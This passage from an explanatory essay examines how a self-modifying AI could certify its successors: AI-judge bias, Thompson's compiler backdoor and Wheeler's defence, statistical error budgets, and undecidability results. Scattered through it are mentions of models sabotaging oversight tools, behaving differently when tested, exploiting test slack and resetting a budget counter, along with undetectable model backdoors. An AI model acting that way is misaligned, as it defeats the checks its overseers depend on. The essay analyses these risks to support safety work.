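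Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that a language model acting as judge gives higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble its own, even after accounting for those models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as the models get better. A judge's preference for its own writing is one case of this pattern, and the reviewer in the Red Queen Gödel Machine that favoured AI-written papers may be another. A system that scores modified copies of itself is therefore likely to score copies that share its errors too highly, and may mark down a copy that has corrected them.

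Training against such judges can make matters worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, has the impression that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. One would expect this from heavy selection on an AI's judgments, though this is one commentator's view and not a measurement.

### How a fault can pass from version to version

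A shared fault can also be deliberate. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Thompson's attack has three steps:

1. Alter the compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a secret password that always works.
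2. Alter it again so that, whenever it compiles a compiler, it adds both alterations.
3. Compile this altered compiler once, then put the original source code back.

The source code is now clean, and anyone may read it. But the running compiler will insert both alterations into the next compiler, which will insert them into the one after that. Comparing successive versions won't reveal the alterations, because every version contains them and produces the same corrupted password program.

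AI companies are getting closer to this arrangement. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) acknowledges that frontier models now help develop their successors. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* considers how a model working as a research assistant could weaken later systems' safeguards or put subtle bugs into the tools that oversee them. The institute has tested three Anthropic models for such behaviour in simulated laboratories. A model could also introduce faults by accident. If the incumbent writes the change, the tests and the training data for its successor, the same blind spot can affect all three.

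David A. Wheeler developed *diverse double-compiling*, a defence against Thompson's attack, and proved it correct in a 2009 dissertation. It needs a second compiler, unrelated to the suspect one.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with the unrelated compiler. This produces a working compiler that should behave as the source code specifies. Its machine code will look different from the suspect's, because the unrelated compiler generates code in its own way.
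2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the result, bit by bit, with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and was compiled from its own source code, the two files in the last step should match exactly, because they come from the same source through compilers that behave identically. If the suspect contains Thompson's trap, they won't match. The first compilation removes the trap, and the second removes the harmless differences that the unrelated compiler introduced. Wheeler tried this on four compilers, including GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate trap, and it exposed the trap.

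The unrelated compiler can have bugs and even traps, provided they do not affect this compilation in the same way. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so someone still has to read that code.

An incumbent made of ordinary code could use the same method by having an unrelated system rebuild the successor from its source. This won't work for neural network weights. Their closest equivalent to source code is the training program and its data, and if a different system prepares that data, the weights will differ even without tampering. The incumbent could then only compare how the two networks behave, which brings back the problem of finding the right inputs.

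### What independence means for an examiner

An AI examiner is independent if it tends to miss different faults than the incumbent does. A different name or manufacturer doesn't guarantee this, because leading models make correlated errors, so it's better to measure it. Suppose testers plant faults in 200 proposed changes, and the incumbent and the examiner each miss 20. If their misses were independent, they would both miss only about two of the same faults. If they both miss 12, the examiner catches just eight of the 20 that got past the incumbent. The measurement applies only to the kinds of fault the testers thought to plant.

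An examiner that works by a different method is probably safer than a second language model reading the same text. A proof checker, a log of commands recorded from outside the sandbox and a run of the code can all be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason the model made the mistake.

Some researchers have instead built the examiner from the system under examination, on the theory that it has the best access to its own workings. These examiners, called *activation oracles*, are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) covers work by Fornasiere and colleagues, who found that the oracles perform significantly worse without a safe base model to build them on. They tested a worst case, in which the model that became the oracle fully expressed the quirks they were looking for. They leave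 open whether an oracle trained on an early version of a model can still audit a later one. The same question applies to an incumbent examining its successor, because the incumbent does not have the new fault but may no longer be able to interpret the system that does.

### When the examiner cannot tell which answer is better

Even an independent examiner has to be able to judge the answers. This is easy at any level of skill for the sorting change, because checking that a list is in order takes far less ability than inventing a fast way to sort it. Judging the answers is harder when the examiner has to choose between two research plans.

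*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well language models do this for research on AI safety. A model wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored the proposals, with four assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, when one researcher preferred a proposal to another, a colleague shared the preference 53 per cent of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 per cent, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident.

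The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals to which a confident researcher gave clearly different scores. Other researchers agree with these choices an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The models matched them 41 to 60 per cent of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, was only narrowly above chance, and only when given the most time to reason. With little reasoning it scored 48 per cent.

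Some of the mistakes followed a pattern. Baig and colleagues found that reversing the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models did 17 points better on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

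Baig and colleagues report that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

The benchmark is small, and each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. One reader of the online post about *TASTE* doubted that the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. Before the discussions, the researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. A proposal to adopt a new judge may be even harder to assess, because its benefits and harm may both take a long time to appear.

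If the successor really is better than the incumbent, it will get some answers right that the incumbent can't assess. A vote by a panel of examiners doesn't solve this, because they may all reject the better answer. Experienced players jeered at Eurisko's fleet and would have voted it down, but it won when the game was played. When outcomes are quick and easy to observe, the incumbent can likewise try the successor's answer and judge it by the result. It can also ask the successor for answers that are easy to check, such as a plan with a proof that it stays within budget, though such checks cover only the parts of the plan that someone can specify.

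Otherwise the incumbent has to rely on an examiner that is often wrong. Suppose the incumbent and a copy disagree on 100 questions and the copy is right on 80. An examiner that picks the right answer 60 per cent of the time will pick the copy's answer on about 56. If another copy is right on only 40, the examiner will pick its answer on about 48. One copy is much better than the incumbent and the other is worse, but their scores are only eight points apart. More questions will make the difference clear if the examiner's errors are random, but not if it keeps preferring the same wrong kind of answer, as the models did with proposals that fitted the question.

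## How many trials a safe decision needs

Even if an examiner judged every answer correctly, the incumbent would still have to decide how many answers to look at before adopting a change. That number depends partly on how many changes are still to come, as Yudkowsky pointed out in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 post that introduced the work on tiling agents.

### Small risks over many changes

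Yudkowsky wanted no self-modification to add a significant separate risk to the total chance of catastrophe. If each change carries the one-in-a-thousand risk used earlier, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 independent changes is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. After 5,000 changes it is over 99 per cent. To keep the total below 1 per cent for 1,000 changes, the incumbent would have to limit the risk of each change to about one in 100,000.

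A thousand proofs from the same axioms share the risk that those axioms are false. If that risk is 1 per cent, the total risk stays at 1 per cent, whereas a thousand changes with separate risks of 1 per cent each would almost certainly include a disaster. Yudkowsky concluded that statistical testing, such as scoring each version by its average on a set of problems, does not suit changes that could be catastrophic. His example was code that affects how the system represents or interprets its goals, which is the judge change.

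The contrast between proof and testing is less sharp than this suggests. A thousand proofs have a single shared source of doubt only if they also share a specification. If each change needs its own specification, each one can be wrong in a different way, and the risks add up again. With testing, the incumbent could demand stronger evidence for each successive change, so that the risks shrink fast enough for their total to stay small. Whether this is practical depends on how much a trial reveals.

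### What a run without failures shows

Let p be the chance that the modified copy fails disastrously on a single trial. Suppose the trials are independent and come from the same mix of tasks as real use (they won't represent real use if the copy recognises a test and behaves differently in it). The chance of passing n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how large p could be while still leaving a 5 per cent chance of a clean run, set the two equal:

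1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because a copy with a higher rate would probably have failed at least once. This is called the *rule of three*. A bound of one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. Raising the confidence to 99.9 per cent changes the bound to about 7/n, so the same one-in-a-million bound takes only about 7 million trials. But if the copy fails and the incumbent repairs it, the repaired copy is a new program and the count starts again.

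The risk that matters is the total over everything the successor will do. If it will handle m tasks, the bound on that total is about 3m/n, where n is the number of test tasks. Keeping the bound to about 1 per cent requires n = 300m, so the incumbent would have to test the copy on 300 times as many tasks as the successor will ever perform.

Butler and Finelli (1993) described this problem in aviation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a flight system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion over ten hours. A system at that limit fails about once in 10¹⁰ hours, so a single copy would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce one failure, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.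 An AI system can run far more copies of itself than that, but together they would still need to run for the same total number of hours.

Tests can also run faster than real use. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs a second, but a system that receives one a day needs far fewer test inputs to cover the same number of hours. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's 1.1 million years of testing shrinks to 1.3 years for the slower system. A judge that rules on one proposed change a day is just as slow, but each verdict takes much longer than a tenth of a second. At an hour per verdict, the 1.3 years becomes about 47,500 years of computing, and someone still has to know which verdicts were right.

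Repairing faults as they appear does not solve this problem. As programmers removed the first six bugs from one program, its failure rate per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent. Butler and Finelli calculated that if that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports the same diminishing returns in data from a command and control system, where multiplying the total testing time by 12 lengthened the average time to the next failure less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and each later fault takes longer to find and improves reliability less when fixed.

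Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that an observer with no prior opinion who sees t hours without a failure should expect an even chance of another t hours without one. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of 9,000 more is only 10 per cent. Someone who wants much more confidence than that needs other evidence, such as a proof or knowledge of how the program works.

Similar reasoning applies to a method's record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion about its success rate should give the next attempt a probability of success of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If an incumbent has made 1,000 changes and all were good, the risk that the next one is bad is therefore about one in a thousand, as in the example above. The chance that the next 1,000 changes are all good is about a half.

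Even that treats each change as another draw from the same source. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, so it seems that a repaired program can be trusted as much as the old one only after it has run for a long time without a failure caused by the repair. The current system's good record is evidence about its successor only to the extent that someone can argue that the change left everything else alone.

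Computing has become much cheaper since then. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said that very long test runs had become feasible. They said other doubts by then mattered more, such as whether the test equipment and the oracle could be fully trusted. Strigini (2025), in *A brief update on inevitable doubt*, recalls that Littlewood began asking in the 1980s how Airbus had turned a requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion flights into a claimed fact. Strigini also notes in these slides that scheduled air travel is remarkably safe. So a system can be much safer than anyone could show in advance, but an incumbent deciding on a successor can rely only on what it can show beforehand.

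### An error budget for all changes together

Showing that a change is an improvement takes far fewer trials than ruling out a rare disaster. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) builds a method on this. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a *statistical certificate*, which is test evidence that a change is an improvement, with a stated bound on the chance of error. Because the risk of error accumulates over many changes, the method also sets an *error budget*, a total allowed chance of wrongly adopting a change, divided among all the changes the system will ever test.

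The method compares the incumbent and the modified copy on the same tasks, with scores between 0 and 1. It works in five steps:

1. Propose changes and, if useful, screen them on development tasks.
2. Choose one. Freeze the copy, the incumbent, the scoring rule, the way of drawing tasks and the test.
3. Give the attempt the next number, k, and record its share of the budget before seeing any results.
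4. Run both versions on freshly drawn tasks. Adopt the copy if the results pass the test, and otherwise keep the incumbent.
5. Record the outcome, and count the share as spent even if the attempt failed or broke off halfway.

If the whole budget is δ, attempt k can use δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 0.05, the first attempt gets 2.5 per cent, the second 0.83 per cent and the tenth 0.045 per cent. Since 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the total never exceeds δ however many attempts there are.

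The main theorem is that the chance of *ever* adopting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ. If change k is not an improvement, the test passes it with probability at most its share of δ, whatever happened in earlier attempts. So the chance that attempt k leads to a wrong adoption is at most that share. The chance of at least one wrong adoption is no more than the sum of the chances for each attempt, and the shares add up to at most δ.

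The attempts need not be independent. The incumbent may use everything it has learned to choose its next proposal, as long as it tests that proposal on newly drawn tasks. If the scoring rule and the mix of tasks never change, with probability at least 1 − δ every adoption raises the system's true average score. This answers Yudkowsky's objection for errors of this kind, because the risks still add up, but their total is fixed in advance.

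The same test result can be strong enough to adopt a change on the third attempt but not on the fourth. In the earlier example of 1,000 shared tasks, the copy solved 70 that the incumbent failed, and failed 40 that the incumbent solved. If neither version were better, each of those 110 tasks would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 70 or more heads would be 0.27 per cent. With a budget of 5 per cent, that is below the third attempt's share of 0.42 per cent but above the fourth's share of 0.25 per cent. Later attempts need stronger evidence because a system that tries more changes has more opportunities to be lucky. If it tested 100 useless changes at 5 per cent each, it would have a 99 per cent chance of adopting at least one.

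Wu and colleagues also give a test that lets the incumbent stop as soon as it has enough evidence. The incumbent starts with one unit of imaginary money and, before each pair of runs, bets a fraction of it on the copy. With a fraction of 0.2, a win for the copy multiplies the money by 1.2, a loss multiplies it by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the copy is no better than the incumbent, the bets make no profit on average, and Ville's inequality then implies that the chance of the money *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. The incumbent therefore sets α to the attempt's share and adopts the copy if the money reaches 1/α, which is 40 units on the first attempt and 2,200 on the tenth. That takes 21 straight wins on the first attempt and 43 on the tenth, or more wins if the copy loses any runs.

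This bound holds at every moment, so the incumbent can look at the results after each pair. With an ordinary test for a fixed number of pairs, someone who keeps looking and stops at a favourable moment loses the guarantee. The bettor must choose the stake, or a mixture of stakes, before seeing the results. A poor choice can make the test miss real improvements, but it doesn't make the test unsafe. For example, at a stake of 0.2, one win and one loss leave 0.96 of the money, so if there are no ties, the copy has to win about 55 per cent of the pairs before the money tends to grow.

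### What a certificate costs

For a test with a fixed number of pairs, it is easy to calculate how many are enough. Let μ be the true average gain, α the attempt's share of the budget and β the acceptable chance of missing a gain of that size. The test passes if the average observed difference exceeds √(2 ln(1/α)/n). A copy with a true gain of μ will, with probability at least 1 − β, show an average of at least μ − √(2 ln(1/β)/n). Putting the two together gives

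n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Suppose the incumbent is testing its tenth change with a budget of 5 per cent, and the test should have a 90 per cent chance of recognising a gain of 2 percentage points. Then α is 0.05/110, μ is 0.02 and β is 0.1. The square roots are 2.77 and 1.52, the square of their sum is 18.4, and 2/μ² is 5,000, so the test needs about 92,000 pairs. The same calculation for other attempts gives the following figures.

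| Attempt | Share of the budget | Pairs for a gain of 2 points | Pairs for a gain of 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 59,000 | 5.9 million |
| 10th | 0.045% | 92,000 | 9.2 million |
| 100th | 0.0005% | 126,000 | 12.6 million |
| 1,000th | 0.000005% | 158,000 | 15.8 million |

The number of pairs needed depends much more on the size of the gain than on the shrinking share. A gain one-tenth as large takes 100 times as many pairs. The thousandth attempt needs less than twice as many pairs as the tenth, although its share is about 9,000 times smaller. The formula assumes the scores vary as much as possible. When the two versions agree on most tasks, a test that counts only the disagreements can use far fewer pairs.

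Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem, estimating the areas under 36 curves. The system could change how finely it divided each curve, and its score was the share of areas it estimated to within a set tolerance. They ran each policy 2,000 times, with 40 proposals per run. One policy, screening alone, adopted a change if it did better on eight sampled tasks. At the looser of two tolerances, 76.5 per cent of the runs under this policy adopted at least one change that was not an improvement, and all of those runs adopted at least one harmful change. With the error budget, no run did. The error budget raised the final score only from 75.8 per cent under screening alone to 77.7 per cent, and it used about 8.9 times as many paired evaluations.

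A simpler policy, which tests each change at a constant 5 per cent with no overall budget, also led to no wrong adoptions. Its score was within 0.02 points of the budgeted policy's, and it used fewer evaluations. At the stricter tolerance, even screening alone led to no mistakes. The budget's advantage is that its guarantee holds for any sequence of proposals, but these proposals were not hard enough to require it.

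In a second, artificial set of trials, the budget did reduce errors. They occurred in at most 0.2 per cent of runs, compared with 3 to 4 per cent under the constant level. But almost all the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes that made no difference. It also prevented useful changes. Where the largest available gains were modest, the system with the budget adopted 0.3 improvements per run instead of 1.3 and ended with about a quarter of the total gain. These trials allowed at most 512 observations per proposal. Within that limit, no test could have given the tenth attempt more than a 15 per cent chance of recognising a gain of 0.1 on the trials' scale.

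Wu and colleagues also ran the method on a real learning system, a neural network that sorts photographs into 100 categories. They trained it, then trained three copies further at different learning rates and chose the most promising. On 25,000 randomly drawn images, the copy alone was right on 3,941 and the incumbent alone on 954, a gain of 11.9 points, so the system adopted the copy. It then repeated the procedure from the new version. The next candidate had scored 0.4 points higher in development, but in the test it alone was right on 401 images and the incumbent alone on 405, so the system kept the incumbent. On a separate set of images, the incumbent scored 77.35 per cent and the rejected candidate 77.39, a difference of only 0.04 points.

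Each of these two tests took about half a minute, while training took about four hours. So certificates can take little time if the task is quick to run and easy to score. At an hour per task, an agent would need 184,000 hours to run the 92,000 pairs above. Two decisions are also too few to show how often the method would go wrong over a long series. The revised paper no longer counts some earlier results as certified improvements. In one, 30 paired runs on another image set showed an average gain of 2.2 points, but the displayed lower bound on the true gain was 66 points below zero.

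### What the certificate leaves uncovered

The certificate concerns an average score, so a change that solves 2 per cent more tasks but wipes a disk once in a million tasks will pass. Even if the copy got through all 92,000 of its test runs without a disaster, by the rule of three its disaster rate could still be as high as about one in 31,000. Yudkowsky's objection was about catastrophes, and for these the error budget helps with the accounting but does not reduce the number of trials needed. Wu and colleagues state that their result does not bound catastrophic losses.

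The guarantee also assumes that the tasks keep coming from the same distribution. Careful accounting doesn't help if the successor meets different tasks in use, or if the incumbent is measuring the wrong thing. The guarantee also requires protecting the evaluator, including the record of how much of the budget the system has used. A system that could reset the attempt number after a restart would get a new budget each time.

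Another limitation is that adoptions eventually stop if the results of any one attempt are never more than some fixed number C times as likely with the actual change as with a useless one, meaning one that makes no difference. The test passes a useless change with a probability no greater than the attempt's share of δ, so it passes a good change with a probability of at most C times that share. Over all attempts, the expected number of adoptions is therefore at most C × δ. Because this is finite, the system almost surely only ever adopts finitely many changes.

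If each attempt uses at most N win-or-lose observations, C is 2ᴺ. For N = 512, C has 155 digits, so the theorem is no practical guide to when progress would end. But the decline can start early. In the artificial trials, the chance of recognising a gain of 0.1 fell from 24 per cent on the first attempt to 5 per cent on the tenth and 1 per cent on the fortieth. Allowing later attempts more observations avoids the problem, and the figures in the table grow slowly enough to make this realistic, as long as the gains do not shrink.

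### Slow decline and growing capacity

Regulators of medical software face a similar choice, because a company may want to update an approved prediction model repeatedly. Wu and colleagues name a 2021 study of this problem by Feng, Emerson and Simon as a main forerunner of their own. It examines *bio-creep*, the gradual decline that builds up when a rule approves any update that is not much worse than what it replaces. Feng and colleagues also studied policies that limit the number of bad approvals over an unlimited period, and found that these policies become less able to approve good updates as the allowance for bad ones runs out. The Statistical Gödel Machine avoids bio-creep by requiring a real improvement on the current system, so it can't adopt a change that only makes the system cheaper to run unless cost is part of the score.

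*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines a different danger. Changes may make the system so flexible that its results on test data are no longer informative. The paper measures flexibility by *VC dimension*, the largest number of examples for which a family of prediction rules can reproduce every possible set of yes-or-no answers. Suppose a system classifies numbers by whether a polynomial is positive or negative. With polynomials of degree up to 999, it can match any answers on 1,000 examples, including random ones, so a perfect score on those examples is no evidence that it has learned anything. A system that keeps raising the degree because its fit improves will reach this point through changes that each look like progress.

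Their theorem covers every prediction rule that the system could reach by modifying itself. A guarantee of learning from a finite sample, whatever the distribution of the data, exists if and only if this whole collection of rules has finite VC dimension. If the dimension is infinite, the system may still succeed on the data it actually meets, but there is no such general guarantee.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore propose two conditions for adopting a change. The new version must beat the old one on validation data by a set margin, and it must belong to a family of limited capacity fixed before anyone looks at those data. With high probability, each adoption then reduces the true error by at least some amount τ. The system can also reuse the same validation data for any number of changes, because the error bound covers every rule in the family at once, but this requires a larger margin. If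 the family has capacity 1,000 and there are 100,000 validation examples, the uncertainty is about 10 points, leaving out a constant factor, and the new version has to win by more than twice that.

The number of adoptions is also limited. If the system starts with an error of 20 per cent, the best rule in the family has an error of 5 per cent and τ is 1 point, at most 15 adoptions are possible. Raising the capacity limit would allow more, but a system that can raise its own limit no longer has the guarantee. Wang, Dorchen and Jin accept that whatever protects the conditions also needs protection, and do not claim to have solved this problem.

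### When the agent produces its own evidence

In all these results, the tasks come from outside the agent. But a deployed agent affects the tasks it gets, since users bring different work to a different assistant, and it may also write its own tests. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts the Statistical Gödel Machine to this situation. The agent's language model stays fixed, and the system changes only the instructions and software around it. To judge a change, the system uses paired runs to compute a lower bound on the gain, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' score distributions. The penalty is there because a change that alters behaviour a lot may also alter the tasks that follow.

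Sengupta does not prove that this is safe. The size of the penalty depends on how strongly the agent's behaviour affects its tasks, which the designer has to know or guess. The agent that proposes the changes might also learn to exploit any slack in the test. As Sengupta notes, breaking a theorem's assumptions removes the guarantee without showing that anything will go wrong. The rule's tolerance also allows changes whose lower bound is slightly below zero, so bio-creep remains possible.

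Sengupta left this test out of the live experiments on software tasks because it took too long to run. Out of 52 tasks, the complete system solved 28 with one language model and 34 with another, compared with 24 and 29 for a control version. Those gains came from the system's other parts, so they are not evidence about the certificate.

Cai, Zhang and colleagues study the same kind of change in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026, first titled *Safe harness self-evolution*). They separate the tasks the incumbent fails from those it already handles. Their rule adopts a change if its gains on the failed tasks would outweigh its effects on the other tasks even if all those effects were losses. For example, if the incumbent fails 20 per cent of its tasks, and the rule allows the average result on the remaining 80 per cent to shift by 5 points, those tasks could lower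 the overall score by 4 points. The repaired failures must therefore add more than 4 points to the overall score, plus an allowance for measurement error.

This caution limits how far the agent can improve. Once it solves about 95 per cent of its tasks, fixing the remaining failures would gain less than the loss the rule allows for, so it can never approve another change, however good. Cai and colleagues raise this limit with a second rule that counts only the losses it measures. But certifying further progress still takes more evaluations as the agent approaches a perfect score. In the worst case, halving the remaining gap at least doubles the number needed. They also construct an example in which the first adopted change is a real improvement but leaves an agent that never produces another suitable change. The certificates described here would not detect this, because they measure how well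 the successor does its tasks, not how well it will improve itself.

Their experiment shows that a system with too little evidence can reject real improvements. An agent wrote 288 changes to its own software for solving data-science problems and tested each one on 48 tasks. Only two passed. Cai and colleagues then ran the changes on other tasks, where by their estimates about a third met the same target for improvement. These estimates are noisy, so they looked more closely at three of the changes and confirmed one that the test had rejected. In the original test, this change had fixed enough failures to raise the overall score by an estimated 15 points, when only 5 were required. But with only 48 tasks, the lower bound on that estimate was 3.8 points, so the agent kept its old software.

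## What undecidability rules out and what it leaves possible

More test tasks would probably have let that agent recognise its improvement. But a theorem about programs in general implies that every sound check will fail to approve some safe successors, however long the check runs. The theorem does not imply that nobody can certify a general AI that keeps modifying itself, although some researchers draw that conclusion.

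### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, is that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. A behavioural property concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks. Never sending a forbidden command, such as one that erases a disk, is a behavioural property, but having fewer than a thousand lines is not, because two programs can behave identically and differ in length.

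The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops when it runs on that input. If such an algorithm existed, someone could use it to write a program D that takes a program's code, works out whether that program stops when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, D would stop exactly when it doesn't stop, which is a contradiction, so the algorithm can't exist.

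Now suppose someone had a checker that always decides correctly whether a program ever sends the forbidden command. It would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program A and input i.
2. Write a new program T. Whatever input T receives, it first simulates A running on i, without letting A send any real commands. If the simulation finishes, T sends the forbidden command.
3. Give T's code to the checker. Nobody needs to run T.
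4. If the checker approves T, A never stops on i. If it rejects T, A does stop.

No algorithm can solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. The same proof works for other behavioural properties if the last action in step 2 is changed. If a program that does nothing counts as unsafe, T should finish by behaving like a known safe program, and the two answers in step 4 swap.

A sound check that always reaches a verdict must therefore reject some safe successors. For example, a check that approves only programs whose code contains no instruction for sending commands would reject every T, including those that never send the command because A never stops. A more precise check could approve more of these safe programs, but not all of them.

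Allowing the check unlimited time doesn't help. A patient tester will eventually catch any program that sends the forbidden command, by running it for n steps on each of the first n inputs and then raising n. But if the program is safe, the tester never reaches a point where it can stop and say so. A search through all possible proofs will likewise find a proof of safety if there is one. If every safe program had a proof, running both searches side by side would settle every case, which Rice's theorem rules out. So in any formal theory that proves only true statements, some safe programs have no proof of safety. (The Löbian obstacle is a different limit, on whether an agent can trust proofs in its own theory.)

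### Whether safety survives the next change

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. Take a fixed procedure that turns the code of any program into the code of its successor. A program keeps its status if it is safe both before and after the change, or unsafe both before and after. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it keeps its status, under three conditions:

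- Safety depends only on behaviour, and a program that never produces any output counts as unsafe.
- Programs that behave alike have successors that behave alike.
- The silent program's successor is also unsafe, and at least one safe program has an unsafe successor.

The second condition makes "keeps its status" a behavioural property. Under the third condition, the silent program has this property and some other program lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies. The second condition is strong, because real changes edit code, and two programs that behave alike may respond differently to the same edit.

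Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even someone who knows the present version is safe has no general way to decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow from the three conditions, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the change makes it respond only to the input 0. Whether the present version is safe is undecidable, but the change makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe also knows that the next one won't be.

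The conclusion does hold when safety means never issuing the forbidden command, though the silent program and its successor are then both safe. Suppose the change turns every request for permission to erase the disk into the command to erase it. A program that simulates program A on input i, and asks for permission if the simulation finishes, is safe whether or not A stops. Its successor is safe only if A never stops, which no general method can decide. So even when an incumbent is known to be safe, there is no general method for deciding whether its successor will be.

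### Two constructions aimed at testing

Gumbau Mezquita adds two constructions that specifically defeat testing. In the first, the testers add one input each day. By day t they have tried inputs 0 to t, and that day's version answers all of these correctly and every larger input wrongly. By the time they add input t + 1, the system has changed to a version that answers it correctly and fails from t + 2 onwards, so every version passes all the tests run so far but still gives infinitely many wrong answers.

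In the second case, the testers always look at the same inputs. The change affects only the system's answer to one input outside this set, so they see the same behaviour before and after. In the earlier example of a routine that accepts the codes 000 to 999, testers who always try the first 200 would never see a change that affects only code 731.

Both constructions depend on knowing which inputs the testers will choose. If the testers draw fresh inputs at random, as the Statistical Gödel Machine requires, the first system will fail almost at once, because nearly all its answers are wrong. The second is harder to catch. A random sample of 200 of the 1,000 codes has a one-in-five chance of including 731, and ten independent samples of that size have an 89 per cent chance of including it at least once. If a routine had 2³²⁰ possible inputs and only one was bad, random draws would practically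 never find it.

The constructions also assume that the checker has access only to the system's answers. Gumbau Mezquita argues that every checker must rely on a limited sample of behaviour because none can inspect infinitely many inputs, but a checker can also read code. Necula's validator can prove that two loops agree for every length without running either, and a checker that reads the routine's code may detect the special case for 731.

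If testers know enough about a program's structure, a few tests can even establish what it will do on every input. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) gives an example that amounts to this. Testers know that a routine reads some of the last three binary digits of a number and reports whether they contain an odd or even number of ones, but they don't know which digits it reads. The inputs 1, 2 and 4 are 001, 010 and 100 in binary, so each answer shows whether the routine reads one particular digit, and the three answers together determine what it will do with every number. Testing 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110) would not be enough, because a routine that reads the last two digits and one that reads only the first of the three give the same answers on all of them but different answers on 1.

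Knowledge of the structure must come from a source such as a proof about the code. Lu shows that no general procedure can extract it from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. Suppose the incumbent answers 0 to every input, while the copy answers 1 to input t if program A stops within t steps, and 0 otherwise. If a procedure could list a finite set of inputs that would expose any difference between them, running the copy on that list would reveal whether A ever stops. No general procedure can determine that, so none can produce a sufficient set of differential tests for every pair of programs. Cryptographers have also shown, under standard assumptions, that someone can plant a change in a machine-learning model that no feasible number of queries will reveal.

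Because of undecidability, a sound check, which never approves an unsafe successor, has to refuse some safe ones, much as a translation validator raises false alarms. The system misses an improvement when this happens. Testing can lead to the opposite error, approving an unsafe successor, because tests are finite. Tests avoid some of the refusals only by giving up soundness, so the fact that no method can prove every safe program safe is a poor argument for relying on them.

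### From "no general algorithm" to "only narrow systems"

Gumbau Mezquita also makes two unjustified claims: that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety, and that such a system is narrow, not general.

Undecidability means that any algorithm for checking the property fails on some programs, but those need not include the incumbent or the modified versions it proposes. Suppose every command passes through a fixed filter that removes a forbidden one, and the system may rewrite anything except the filter and the connection to it. A short proof then shows that no later version can execute the forbidden command, even if the system's behaviour never stops changing. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that the theorem need not apply if the system may make only a small, fixed set of changes, though this limits its ability to improve itself. The filter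 allows many more changes than that, but it works only for properties that a filter can detect. A forbidden command is easy to detect, but nobody knows how to write a filter for "causes no harm".

Whether a system is narrow doesn't depend on whether its behaviour is still changing. A programming language interpreter can run any program written in that language, though its own behaviour may stay the same for decades, while a chess program that improves every week is still narrow.

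Gumbau Mezquita also argues against having one AI supervise another. A supervisor able to examine a general system must itself be general, so it needs its own supervisor, and the top supervisor is always uncertified. This argument assumes that every supervisor modifies itself and must work out on its own whether the system below is safe. A proof checker does neither, because its code can stay fixed and the system proposing a change must supply the proof.

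### Choosing a successor that is easy to check

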